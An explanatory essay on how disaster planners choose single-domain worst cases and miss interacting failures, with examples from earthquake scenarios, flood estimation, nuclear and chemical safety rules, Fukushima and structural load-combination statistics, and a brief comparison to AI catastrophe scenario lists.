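# Compound worst cases: how AI catastrophe scenarios miss failures that interact

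## What a worst-case scenario is and how planners choose one

A worst-case scenario is the most severe outcome that a planner considers reasonable to prepare for in a given situation. Engineers, emergency managers and governments all use such scenarios, and the British government calls its version the "reasonable worst-case scenario". The scenario gives planners something definite to plan for, such as a depth of water for a dam engineer or a number of fires for a fire chief. It can also save work. If the largest plausible leak from a chemical plant would not reach the nearest house, planners don't need to trace the smaller ones.

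Planners choose a "reasonable" worst case rather than the worst one imaginable, because preparation costs money and because responders learn little from a drill for a disaster beyond any possible response. Some critics think planners already go too far, and spend money on remote dangers that they could have spent on likely ones.

### Hazard, vulnerability and risk

Disaster planners give the words hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk specific meanings. *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference page on the United Nations site PreventionWeb, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets in the hazard's way. *Vulnerability* (2017), from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), gives the official definition of vulnerability as the conditions that make people or systems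 more susceptible to a hazard's effects. Disaster risk is the likelihood of loss in a given period, and it depends on all three. A large earthquake poses little risk under empty desert but a large risk under a town of old brick houses, even though the hazard is the same.

A scenario is one imagined course of events, usually with a place and a size, and sometimes with a date and an hour. PreventionWeb distinguishes deterministic assessments, which estimate the impact of a single scenario, from probabilistic ones, which consider all possible scenarios with their likelihoods and impacts. A worst-case assessment is deterministic because the planner picks one event and estimates its impact.

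### A chosen earthquake on a chosen fault

In 2008 the US Geological Survey and its partners wrote an unusually thorough earthquake scenario for southern California as the basis for a public drill. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southernmost 300 km of the San Andreas Fault at 10 a.m. on November 13, 2008. It estimates that the earthquake would cause about 1,800 deaths and $213 billion in losses.

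They chose this earthquake because it was likely. That stretch of the fault produces one of about this size every 150 years on average, and part of it had not moved for more than 300 years. "It is not the worst earthquake possible," they wrote. The San Andreas can produce a larger one, and the region has more than 300 faults capable of damaging earthquakes. A shorter account, *The ShakeOut Earthquake Scenario* (Perry, Cox and colleagues, 2008), called it "deliberately not a worst-case scenario" and described it as an event worth preparing for. Lucy Jones, the drill's chief scientist, gave a more practical reason in the Los Angeles Times article *Fake 'Big One' hits Southland*: "The worst-case scenario would have required much larger computers."

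A site may have no single worst-case earthquake, even though the traditional method of assessing seismic hazard depends on choosing one. The National Academies' *Seismic Hazard Analysis* describes the method in four steps: identify the faults that affect a site, measure how far away they are, select the "controlling earthquake" that could shake the site hardest, and calculate the shaking. In *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Baker (2015) illustrates the problem with the third step by imagining a site near two faults. The closer one can produce a magnitude 6.5 earthquake and the more distant one a 7.5. The smaller, closer earthquake causes stronger fast vibration, and the larger one causes stronger slow vibration. Since different buildings respond to different vibrations, neither earthquake is worst for all of them.

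Even after planners choose an earthquake, the shaking varies widely. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, one measure of shaking ranged from 0.15 g to more than 1 g at instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Engineers sometimes add one standard deviation to the average prediction, but Baker points out that about 16% of recordings will still be higher.

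What the seismologist can estimate is how often earthquakes of each size occur. The usual rule is

log₁₀ λ = a − bm

where λ is the yearly number of earthquakes larger than magnitude m, a reflects how active the region is, and b is typically close to 1. Each extra unit of magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. The finite size of faults does impose some limit, but well before reaching it a planner has to decide how rare is rare enough. Cornell (1968) was already complaining about "ill-defined single numbers" such as the "maximum credible" intensity. Engineers later kept the initials MCE and changed what they stood for: the Maximum Credible Earthquake became, as Baker recounts, the Maximum Considered Earthquake. The new name is more honest, since larger earthquakes are likely to be credible too.

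### The most rain that could fall

Meteorologists went further than seismologists and defined their worst case as a physical limit. For more than 75 years, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), US engineers have built high-hazard dams and nuclear plants to withstand floods from the "probable maximum precipitation". The official definition is the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, place and season.

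Nobody can observe that quantity, so meteorologists construct it. They start from a catalogue of extreme storms and decide which of them could have happened over the site in question. They then scale up the rain, on the assumption that a storm with more moisture available would have dropped proportionately more:

scaled rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum moisture ÷ actual moisture)

Moisture here means all the water vapour in a column of air. If a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water, and the air at that place could hold 60 mm, planners scale the rainfall up to 600 mm. Mountainous areas need a further correction.

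Each step involves judgment, and some of the data are odd. In July 1942 a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours, an amount measured with a mason jar. Estimates of maximum rainfall for much of the eastern United States still depend heavily on how far from Smethport meteorologists judge that such a storm could occur. Rain has sometimes exceeded these estimates, and the National Academies' committee calls the question of whether rainfall has any upper bound "at best unsettled".

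The committee therefore wants to replace the limit with a depth that has an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded. It asked federal and state agencies to set that probability, since the choice is not a meteorological one. Present estimates of the limit correspond very roughly to yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so designing all of them to the 1-in-10,000 level would expose about two a year to catastrophic failure, which the committee thought the public would probably not accept.

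A dam has to survive a flood, and the "probable maximum flood" depends largely on the rain but also on the state of the river basin before the storm. The same rain makes a bigger flood on soaked ground. The committee discussed the link between rain and flood, but even within this one hazard, its study did not cover the detailed methods for calculating the flood.

### The accident a plant must survive

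Engineers are the most open about how they choose a worst case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Design-basis accident* describes an imagined accident that a nuclear facility must withstand without losing what it needs to keep the public safe. The US Energy Department's *Design Basis* refers to values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds of design". Accidents beyond these bounds are possible, but designers did not fully consider them because, in the words of the NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents*, "they were judged to be too unlikely". The NRC has these accidents analysed as well, to learn what a design can withstand.

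The NRC's *Design-basis phenomena*, a one-sentence definition, lists earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods as natural events that a nuclear plant must withstand. It doesn't specify whether the plant must withstand two of them at once.

The US rule on chemical accidents is more specific, and shows exactly where one worst case ends. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), a plant that holds more than a threshold amount of a listed toxic or flammable substance must calculate how far a worst-case release would do harm. For a toxic gas the owner assumes that:

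- the fullest single vessel or pipe empties in 10 minutes, at ground level;
- the wind blows at only 1.5 metres per second, in very stable air that barely dilutes the gas;
- the temperature is the highest of the past three years.

Together, these assumptions can be harsher than real weather, because air that stable is typical of calm nights, while record highs occur in the afternoon. The rule also lets an owner count a dike or other passive barrier only if it would survive the event that caused the release.

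Yet the rule's worst case covers only a single vessel or pipe, and leaves out whatever might drain from connected equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the rule, explains in *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated* that if a pipe with a closed valve joins two tanks, the owner does not have to add their contents together. An earthquake that cracked both tanks would release more than the official worst case. Primatech, a safety consultancy, reports that EPA once asked for comments on whether counting everything in one location "would better represent the true worst-case scenario", but the version of the rule in force in June 2026 still counts one vessel.

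Other regulators define the worst case differently. The U.S. federal oil-spill rule adds together all the above-ground tanks that lack a proper basin or wall to catch a leak. So an oil depot and a chemical plant with identical rows of unprotected tanks could have very different worst cases on paper.

### Where the planning stops

In each of these fields, planners choose a worst case by deciding how severe an event to plan for, such as how big an earthquake or how much rain, and which kinds of events to include. They tend to include only events from their own field. A seismologist, for example, plans for a terrible earthquake but not for a hurricane at the same time.

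Planners' records and responsibilities often cover only some hazards. A catalogue of storms doesn't include earthquakes, a plant owner is responsible for the plant's own tanks, and an agency is responsible for the hazards the law assigns to it. The result is a single-domain worst case, which involves one kind of hazard or failure and assumes everything else is normal. The alternative is a compound worst case, which combines two or more failures whose joint probability or joint harm nobody can work out by looking at each one alone.

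The ShakeOut scenario shows that planners can look well beyond their own subject and still leave out conditions that would make a disaster worse. More than 300 people from many professions contributed. They traced the earthquake's effects through landslides, broken water mains, blocked roads and about 1,600 fires. The fires caused roughly half of the deaths. However, Jones and colleagues assumed a typical dry, breezy November day without Santa Ana winds, the hot desert winds that drive southern California's worst wildfires. They did not model wildfires explicitly, and they put fire damage to buildings at $40 billion, the bottom of a range that went up to $100 billion.

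An emergency manager named Renteria told Government Technology that an earthquake in the season of strong Santa Ana winds "would be the worst-case scenario". Fierce Santa Ana winds set in with the first of three fires on Thursday, November 13, 2008, the same day as the scenario's imaginary earthquake. By the following Monday, the catastrophe-modelling firm AIR Worldwide (2008) reported, the fires had burned more than 40,000 acres and destroyed around 1,000 homes. The timing was a coincidence and does not make a great earthquake in high wind likely, but the strong winds that the scenario left out were an ordinary feature of the season.

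One scenario cannot establish a general habit, though. People who remark on the seismologist and the meteorologist usually do so in passing, without a study of actual plans to support them, and there are reasons to doubt them. PreventionWeb has an entry for "compound risk", in which hazards interact and do more harm than the sum of the separate events. Building codes have rules for combining loads. The chemical rule's worst-case calculation counts one vessel, but its prevention section requires some plants to review natural hazards that could cause or worsen a release. Both the claim that planners generally leave combinations out and the assumption that doing so is always a mistake need testing.

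AI companies, governments and researchers who want to prevent catastrophes also work from scenario lists, meaning any set of scenarios, risk categories or threat models that helps them decide what to prepare for or test. The lists commonly sort dangers into risk domains such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system). Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses in a system or plan by trying to make it fail. A biologist may test whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, while a security specialist checks whether it can break into a network. This sensible division of labour resembles the one between the seismologist and the meteorologist, and it raises the same question of whether the lists, and the tests built on them, stop at similar boundaries.

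## Four ways in which failures combine

Two failures that happen together may be unrelated, one may have caused the other, both may have the same cause, or they may have separate causes but compete for the same limited help. Planners need to know which, because the remedies differ. For example, strengthening a water main can keep it from bursting and flooding an electrical substation, but it won't protect the substation from an earthquake that would break both.

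### Coincidence

A coincidence is two causally unrelated failures that happen to overlap in time. *The growth in compound weather and climate event research in the decade* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of successive heavy rains caused by different atmospheric processes. The first rain doesn't cause the second, but a town may still flood twice in a month.

If two failures are independent, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities:

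P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two kinds of storm are unrelated and each arrives in one week out of 20, they should arrive in the same week about once in 400 weeks. If they actually arrive together once every 50 weeks, something connects them, even if nobody knows what. A single overlap shows very little, so it is hard to prove that a particular disaster was a coincidence, and at best an investigator can look hard for a connection without finding one.

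The joint probability of a coincidence can be calculated from the separate probabilities, so a coincidence counts as a compound worst case only if the joint harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms. Two house fires on the same night in a town with one fire engine would qualify. Two house fires in towns 500 km apart usually wouldn't.

### Trigger

A trigger is one failure that causes another. The 2015 Gorkha earthquake in Nepal set off more than 24,000 landslides, which added to a death toll of nearly 9,000, according to *The geography of multi hazards* (2025), an article on the European Geosciences Union's blog. In such mountains, a landslide can then block a river, causing a flood that sets off more landslides. A chain of triggers like this is called a cascade.

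The order of two events is weak evidence that the first triggered the second. Landslides that follow an earthquake in Nepal, for example, may be due to the monsoon. An investigator would check whether there were far more fresh landslides than in an ordinary year, and whether they clustered where the ground shook hardest.

The best evidence that one failure causes another comes from removing the first and seeing whether the second still happens. This is impossible with an earthquake, but climate scientists can do it in a model. Dry summers tend to be hot, perhaps because cloudless weather causes both, or perhaps because dry soil has little water left to evaporate and cool the air. In 2009 Koster and colleagues switched off the interaction between land and atmosphere in one climate model, and the link between low rainfall and heat almost disappeared. This suggests that dry soil causes much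 of the heat, at least in that model. The link weakened when other researchers tried something similar in a second model. *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, a set of slides by Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, reproduces an account of the 2009 experiment.

### Common cause

The jet stream sometimes settles into a pattern of seven large waves around the Northern Hemisphere. Kornhuber and colleagues found in 2020 that simultaneous heatwaves in western Europe and western Asia were 16 times as likely in weeks with this pattern as in other summer weeks. Simultaneous heatwaves were three times as likely in west-central North America and western Europe, and 22 times as likely in all three regions, but the last figure comes from only three events, two of which coincided with the pattern. Zscheischler and colleagues use the study to illustrate heatwaves that occur together across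 the globe.

A heatwave in France does not cause one in Kazakhstan. The waves are a common cause, meaning a single condition that makes several failures happen together although none causes the others. If the condition C explains the whole connection between failures A and B, then

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

where the vertical bar means "given". In weeks when the wave pattern is present, a heatwave in Europe should be no more likely if Asia has one too. If the two still go together more than chance predicts, something else connects them as well. The 16-fold increase is good evidence that the waves matter, but it doesn't rule out other links.

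People can easily mistake a common cause for a cascade, especially when the failures happen one after another. A storm may cut the power at noon and the telephones at one o'clock. The power cut could have triggered the telephone failure, if the telephone exchange's batteries ran out after an hour. The storm could also have caused both failures separately, by knocking a tree onto each line.

### Weakened response

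On July 16, 2007, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Niigata, Japan, and a transformer caught fire at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. Staff couldn't put the fire out. The local fire brigade had a rush of other calls to answer, and the transformer burned for nearly two hours before the brigade arrived and put it out, according to the disaster journalist 牧馴 (2010) in *耐震設計審査指針に「想定外」をなくす決意を*.

The other emergencies made the fire last longer, though they did not start it. This is a weakened response, in which one failure uses up or damages what people need to withstand the next. The event also involved a common cause, since the earthquake produced both the fire and the competing calls. The four relations describe links between failures, so one disaster can contain several of them.

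To show a weakened response, an investigator has to compare the same shock with and without the earlier failure. Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues made this comparison for plants in *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, using satellite and weather data from 1981 to 2018. A bright spring dries the soil, both directly and by making crops grow faster and use more water. In their model, a dry summer after an ordinary spring had a 10% chance of leaving crops with exceptionally few leaves (in the lowest 5% of years). After an extremely bright spring, the chance was 30%. The effect in a typical year must be much smaller, because "extremely bright" means four standard deviations above average, which almost never happens. Information about the spring did not improve the predictions for forests, which can reach deeper water.

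### How weather researchers sort combinations

Climate scientists have their own way of classifying combinations, and they have disagreed about whether to include coincidences. In 2014 Leonard and colleagues restricted compound events to those involving statistically dependent variables or events, which excluded coincidences. Brett and colleagues recount that Zscheischler and colleagues included them again in 2018 by defining a compound event more broadly, as any combination of drivers or hazards that contributes to risk for society or the environment. A driver is whatever produces the hazard, such as the stalled high-pressure system that causes a heatwave. The broader definition is now the usual one.

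In 2020 Zscheischler's group divided these events into four types, in the review *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events*.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Nearest of the four relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned | An earlier weather or climate condition makes a hazard's effects worse | Warmth brought leaves out early in the northeastern United States in 2010, and a May frost damaged them | Weakened response |
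| Multivariate | Several drivers or hazards cause harm in one place at the same time | A storm brings heavy rain inland and a surge at the coast | Common cause, sometimes with a trigger |
| Temporally compounding | One hazard follows another in the same place | Repeated heavy rains make Lake Maggiore flood | Any of the four |
| Spatially compounding | Hazards in several connected places add up | El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, contributes to maize failures on several continents | Usually common cause |

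The match is loose because the typology mostly sorts events by when and where the hazards occur, while the four relations sort them by how the failures are connected. In September 2017 three hurricanes, Katia, Irma and Jose, were active in the Atlantic at once, and Zscheischler and colleagues list them as temporally compounding. Favourable ocean conditions may have been a common cause, or the timing may have been partly luck. An island still clearing up after one hurricane would also have been less able to respond to the next. The label fits in every case, so a planner can't use it to work out which explanation is right.

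Triggers have no type of their own. They turn up within the others, as when drought dries the soil and makes a heatwave worse.

Even the closest match, between preconditioned events and weakened response, is imperfect. Rain on a snow-covered hillside is a preconditioned event, because the melting snow adds to the flood, but no defence has failed. A fire brigade busy with earthquake calls is an example of weakened response, but it doesn't fit the typology, which covers only preconditions due to weather or climate. The group acknowledges that some events belong to more than one type and that the typology needs "soft boundaries".

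Earthquakes fall outside the typology. They belong to the wider study of multiple hazards, where researchers have often mapped each hazard separately and overlaid the maps. The combined map shows which valleys face both floods and landslides, but not whether one would set off the other. Another EGU article calls this method a "multi-layer single-hazard approach".

### Cascades, systemic risk and polycrisis

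Cascades are one kind of compound event, but many compound events, such as the heatwaves in Europe and Asia, are not cascades. The heatwaves are compound because they share a cause, but stopping one would not stop the other.

Systemic risk is the danger that a whole system will stop working because trouble in one part spreads or because many parts fail from a shared weakness. The usual example is a bank whose collapse makes other banks afraid to lend. Systemic risk is a feature of how a system is built, whereas a compound event happens on a particular occasion. A banking system can therefore carry a large systemic risk for years without a single failure.

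A polycrisis is several crises whose interaction does more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. If H stands for harm, then

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

Some compound events fail this test. A fire can't destroy a house that an earthquake has already flattened, so the two together may do less damage than the sum of what each would do alone. A fire and a broken water main pass easily because they are much worse together. A cascade isn't always a polycrisis either, since the first failure may be trivial and the last may cause nearly all of the harm.

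### What failed at Fukushima

At 14:46 on March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running, and the other three were idle for inspection. TEPCO, the plant's owner, reported that the running reactors shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel gives off heat long after a reactor stops, so the plant still needed power to cool it.

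It lost power in stages:

- The earthquake cut off the supply from outside. Japan's Ministry of the Environment attributes this to collapsed transmission towers and failed circuit breakers, among other things.
- Emergency diesel generators started and kept the cooling systems running.
- About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the generators, other electrical equipment and the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling.
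- Batteries flooded or ran down, and operators lost the ability to monitor and cool the reactors, according to TEPCO's *Accident Review*.

The earthquake was the common cause of the tsunami and the loss of outside power. Neither of those caused the other, so this was not a simple cascade. Losing outside power also weakened the response, because it left the plant dependent on its diesel generators. It is hard to say how much difference that made, because the tsunami also flooded equipment that would have distributed power from outside.

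The tsunami was in turn a common cause of failures at several reactors. A spare generator helps if the first one breaks down, but much less if the same flood can reach both.

The reactors failed together mainly because the same water reached them, but some failures then triggered others, both within a reactor and between reactors. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a device that could cool the reactor for a time without pumps. Science Council of Japan (2017) concluded that the loss of power almost completely closed the condenser's valves and stopped it working. Unit 4 was idle and had no fuel in its reactor, but hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed into its building through shared pipes and exploded.

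TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami* describes how the company determined that the tsunami, not the shaking, knocked out the generators. The emergency power equipment kept running after the main shock, and then all of it failed within a short time. That pointed to a common cause, and only an earthquake or the tsunami could have acted over such a wide area. No aftershock was recorded at that moment, but the timing fit the tsunami's arrival.

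The argument depends on when each failure happened, which is disputed for Unit 1. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that something other than the tsunami might have knocked out one of the unit's two emergency power supplies, and it couldn't rule out that the shaking had caused a small leak of cooling water. Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist on the commission, discusses the dispute in the Seismological Society of Japan's *Nuclear Power Plants in Japan and Earth Science* (2015). The shaking beneath the plant peaked at an estimated 675 gal (a gal is an acceleration of 1 cm per second squared), compared with 600 gal in the design standard, and the strong part lasted about twice as long as the standard assumed. In 2013 Ito, who had helped the commission, used newly released TEPCO data to argue that both of Unit 1's emergency power supplies had failed before the tsunami reached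 them.

The plant's recorder took readings only once a minute. One generator was supplying its normal current at 15:35:59 and almost none at 15:36:59, so its supply failed within that minute. The readings don't show why it failed, or when the generator itself stopped running. The Science Council blamed the flooding, and the tsunami remains the better explanation for the plant as a whole. But if Ito is right about Unit 1, a higher sea wall would not have saved that unit's power supply.

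A planner could count Fukushima as one disaster, because none of it would have happened that day without the earthquake, or as several, because people needed at least three different defences: strong buildings, high ground and distance from a damaged reactor. The serious mistake would be to treat the earthquake, the tsunami, the power cut and the generator failures as independent, because multiplying four small probabilities would make the combination look almost impossible.

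### Ishibashi's warning

In October 1997 Ishibashi published an article in the Japanese science magazine *Kagaku* about *genpatsu-shinsai* (his term, combining "nuclear power plant" and "earthquake disaster"). He warned that a large earthquake could cut off both outside power and the backup diesel generators, and that several reactors could go out of control at the same time, with possible meltdowns and hydrogen explosions. He also foresaw deaths among hospital patients during the evacuation. This summary comes from Hayashi (林, 2013), who edited the article and thought that the events of 2011 had followed it closely.

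Ishibashi's main point in *Genpatsu-Shinsai* (2003) was that an earthquake and a nuclear accident would each weaken the response to the other. Ishibashi argued that earthquake damage would make it extremely difficult to control the accident or evacuate people from it, while radiation would make earthquake rescue impossible. The nuclear accident would therefore "be left to expand to the maximum scale". Planners would miss this if they prepared for an earthquake assuming that rescuers could enter the area, or for a nuclear accident assuming that the roads were open.

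According to Hayashi, nuclear specialists did not rebut Ishibashi effectively. Haruki Madarame, then a professor at the University of Tokyo, dismissed him as "a nobody in nuclear engineering" (translation from Bloomberg, quoted by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2011) in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission head dismissed seismologist*). Madarame was head of the Nuclear Safety Commission when the accident happened. Other critics complained that Ishibashi was stirring up fear without offering a solution, although he had proposed shutting the plants down.

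He joined the panel revising Japan's earthquake guidelines for nuclear plants in December 2001, and walked out of its final meeting in August 2006 because he could not accept the final draft or how the panel had reached it. Under the new guidelines, designers were supposed to consider tsunamis that accompany earthquakes, so the rules covered at least one trigger before 2011.

The 2007 earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa at 993 gal, more than twice the design value of 450 gal. In *Why Worry?*, Ishibashi argued that a stronger earthquake a little closer to the plant, with all seven reactors running, could have caused the combined disaster he feared.

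Ishibashi was right about the combination but less accurate about the details. He thought Hamaoka, southwest of Tokyo, was the most dangerous plant and that an accident there could force tens of millions of people to leave the capital region. In Hayashi's summary, the 1997 article also puts more weight on violent shaking than most accounts of Fukushima do. One good forecast doesn't show how many similar warnings came to nothing. Still, Madarame commented on Ishibashi's standing in the field without answering his argument about earthquakes.

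Ishibashi also blamed his own profession in *Nuclear power plants in the seismic Japanese Islands and earthquake science* (2013). He wrote that Japanese earthquake scientists had not been eager to share their latest knowledge with the nuclear industry or to tell the public about the dangers. Many may have kept quiet to stay politically neutral, but he thought their silence amounted to telling people the plants were safe.

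## When ignoring combinations is safe, and when it is not

Structural engineers deliberately ignore some combinations of loads, and they have worked out when this is safe. A bridge has to carry its own weight and traffic, and withstand wind, river currents and perhaps an earthquake. Building it to survive the worst of all of these at once would cost far more, and the bridge would almost never need the extra strength.

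### One load at its peak

In 1970 the civil engineer Carl Turkstra proposed a simple rule for combining loads. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech*, a note for foundation engineers, explains that the rule is based on the observation that when one load is extreme, the others are often near their average values. With five loads, for example, the engineer calculates five totals, each with a different load at its peak and the others at ordinary values, and designs for the largest.

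Suppose the worst wind in a bridge's lifetime pushes on it with 100 tonnes, and ordinary wind with 20. The river pushes with 60 tonnes at worst and 10 normally. Adding each peak to the ordinary level of the other force gives 110 tonnes (worst wind, ordinary river) and 80 tonnes (ordinary wind, worst river). The engineer designs for 110 tonnes rather than the 160 that both peaks would produce together. The US code for highway bridges takes essentially this approach. Pystra's *Load Combinations*, the documentation of a free program for calculating how reliable a structure is, uses the same assumption by default.

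The rule can underestimate the worst total. A day with 80 tonnes of wind and 50 of water would load the bridge with 130 tonnes, although neither force is at its peak. Such days are very rare if the wind and the river are unrelated, but a single storm can bring both strong wind and high water. *Extensions of Turkstra's rule and their application*, a later article in the journal *Structural Safety*, deals with loads that depend on each other.

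Building codes also used the cruder method of adding up the peaks and multiplying by a reduction factor. A factor of three-quarters would turn the bridge's 160 tonnes into 120, whether the loads were brief and unrelated or arrived in the same storm. Wen (1977), in *Statistical Combination of Extreme Loads*, treated each load as a random process, taking account of how often it arrives, how long it lasts and how much its strength varies. He concluded that the reduction factors in the codes were inadequate. Turkstra and Madsen (1980), in *Load Combinations in Codified Structural Design*, compared the two kinds of rule and preferred to combine one load at its peak with lower values of the other loads.

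The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) publishes the main US standard for the loads that buildings must withstand. ASCE's *Newly Updated Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria* (2021) announced an edition that covers hazards including earthquakes, wind, floods, snow and fire, and how to combine them. Designers who follow the standard check wind and earthquakes separately. In *The building is affected by the wind and earthquake*, Mokarramaydenlou (2020) asked fellow engineers about a building that faces both at once, and one of them, Christian Parker, quoted the standard: "Wind and seismic loads need not be considered to act simultaneously." The consultancy S. K. Ghosh Associates describes US practice the same way.

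Parker pointed out that the standard does combine rain with snow, and wind with ice, because the same weather can bring both. Designers in coastal flood zones have to combine strong wind with flood water for the same reason. Engineers don't combine wind with earthquakes because they have good reason to think the two are unrelated, and because both are brief.

### How often two unrelated events overlap

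Let r₁ and r₂ be the number of times a year that two events occur, and let d₁ and d₂ be how long each lasts, in years. An overlap can begin in two ways:

- The second event starts during the first. The first event is under way for a fraction r₁d₁ of the time, and the second starts r₂ times a year, so this happens about r₂ × r₁d₁ times a year.
- The first event starts during the second. By the same reasoning, this happens about r₁ × r₂d₂ times a year.

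Adding the two gives

overlaps per year ≈ r₁ × r₂ × (d₁ + d₂)

Wen and Pearce (1981) start from this formula in *Stochastic Models for Dependent Load Processes*. It assumes that both events arrive at random, that neither affects the other, and that each is happening only a small part of the time.

Take an earthquake that occurs once in 500 years and a storm that occurs once in 100 years and lasts a day. The shaking lasts a minute or so, which is short enough to ignore:

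0.002 × 0.01 × (1/365) ≈ 0.000000055

The two overlap about once every 18 million years, and only for as long as the shaking lasts.

A planner can decide whether that is rare enough to ignore by comparing it with the earthquake alone. Only one in 36,500 of these earthquakes strikes during such a storm, so the storm would have to add 36,500 times the earthquake's own harm for the combination to contribute as much to the average yearly loss as the earthquake alone. A storm could plausibly double the harm by grounding helicopters and soaking people who have lost their homes, but it could not multiply it by tens of thousands.

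The chance of an overlap grows with the number of pairs a planner faces. A list of 50 hazards contains 1,225 pairs. If every pair were as rare as this one, some pair would overlap about once in 15,000 years. That might matter to the designer of a large dam, but most planners have likelier disasters to prepare for.

Multiplying the yearly rates of two events gives roughly how often both would occur in the same year. A common mistake is to treat this as how often they would occur at the same moment. Parker multiplied a 700-year wind by a 500-year earthquake and got one coincidence in 350,000 years, but if the wind lasts a day, they would occur at the same moment only about once in 128 million years.

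Parker also worked backward and found that a 25-year wind and a 25-year earthquake would coincide about once in 700 years. He judged that the two together would push on a building less than either of the events it was already designed for. Accounting for duration strengthens his case, because a day-long storm and a brief earthquake would coincide once in 700 years only if each were the kind of event that occurs about every 17 months.

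The argument works only when both events are rare. Moderate events overlap much more often than extreme ones. In August 2023, for example, a magnitude 5.1 earthquake struck near Ojai, California, while Tropical Storm Hilary was passing over the region. Everyday conditions overlap with other events even more often. If the strong Santa Ana winds that the ShakeOut scenario left out blew on 20 days a year, about one southern California earthquake in 18 would strike on one of those days.

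Two hazards that occur only in the same three months of the year will overlap four times as often as you would calculate from their yearly averages, even if nothing else connects them. This would affect a calculation for heatwaves and wildfires, but not one for an earthquake and a storm, because earthquakes have no season.

### When the damage lasts, or one event causes the other

A storm may pass in a day, but an earthquake can leave a building weak for months. What matters then is how long the building stays weak. If nobody repairs it for a year, d₁ rises from about a minute to one year:

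0.002 × 0.01 × (1 + 1/365) ≈ 0.00002

The rate rises about 365-fold, to 2 in 100,000 a year, even though neither the earthquake nor the storm has become more common. Repairing the building within a month would reduce the rate to about 1.7 in a million, so faster repairs can lower this risk without making the building stronger.

Even 2 in 100,000 may be too low, because a weaker storm can bring down a damaged building. If a storm that occurs once in ten years is enough, the rate is 2 in 10,000.

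Parker was not worried by this possibility. He wrote that such buildings have in general already "failed" in the first event, and that extra design requirements would not protect them. David Thompson, another engineer in the discussion, believed that the earthquake rules are meant to let people get out, and do not really cover whether the building could withstand anything afterwards. That aim is reasonable for an office block that people can leave, but less so for a hospital that has to stay open or a damaged levee that still has a river behind it. Parker's figure of one in 350,000 years is also about right for this question, because a 700-year wind would hit a building within a year of a 500-year earthquake about that often.

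If one event can trigger the other, the calculation changes completely:

joint rate = r₁ × P(second event | first event)

An earthquake can't cause a storm, but it can start a fire or break a dam. If an earthquake that occurs once in 500 years triggers a second disaster one time in ten, the two occur together 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. This result doesn't depend on how rare the second disaster normally is or how long it lasts. A fire that would otherwise occur once in a thousand years has a one-in-ten chance of starting on the day of the earthquake.

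| How the events are connected | Joint rate per year | About once in | Extra harm needed to match the earthquake's share of average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence, with a storm lasting one day | 5.5 in 100 million | 18 million years | 36,500 times the earthquake's harm |
| Earthquake damage lasts a year | 2 in 100,000 | 50,000 years | 100 times |
| Earthquake triggers the second event one time in ten | 2 in 10,000 | 5,000 years | 10 times |

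The one-in-ten chance is an assumption, but a much weaker trigger would still matter. If the earthquake caused the second disaster just one time in a thousand, the pair would be 36 times as common as the coincidence in the first row. A planner who leaves out a pair because it is so unlikely is therefore assuming that the two events are almost unconnected. The exact rate of each event matters less, since the joint rate would only double if the storm were twice as common as the records suggest.

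Sometimes nobody knows whether a connection exists. One engineer in the discussion quoted a 2018 article about the geophysicist Shimon Wdowinski, who suspects that very wet tropical cyclones can help trigger earthquakes months or years later. The rain causes landslides, rivers carry the debris out to sea, and the loss of weight changes the stress in the Earth's crust. Wdowinski got the idea from Haiti, where four storms in 2008 preceded the 2010 earthquake, and planned to test it in Taiwan, which has more cyclones and earthquakes. Parker replied that even if this is right, the two would not hit a building at the same moment. But the delay would protect a building only if someone repaired the storm damage before the earthquake.

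### When one event brings several loads

Wen and Pearce studied loads with a common cause, with nuclear plants and offshore platforms in mind. A single storm may bring extreme wind, waves and surge, and an earthquake may shake a reactor, start a fire and break a cooling pipe. In their model, a "parent" event occurs at random, and each load follows after a random delay.

In one example, the parent event occurs once a year and always produces two loads. Each load arrives after an average delay of about 9 hours and lasts about 50 minutes. An engineer who assumed that the loads were independent would expect them to overlap once in 5,000 years. In the model they overlap about once in 10 years, or 500 times as often.

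With the kind of random delay that Wen and Pearce assumed, the gap between the two arrivals also averages about 9 hours. Each load lasts about a tenth of that, so the second has roughly a one-in-ten chance of arriving before the first ends.

The error is far larger with three loads. If the loads were independent, all three would overlap 3 times in 100 million years. In the model, they overlap about once a century, more than 300,000 times as often.

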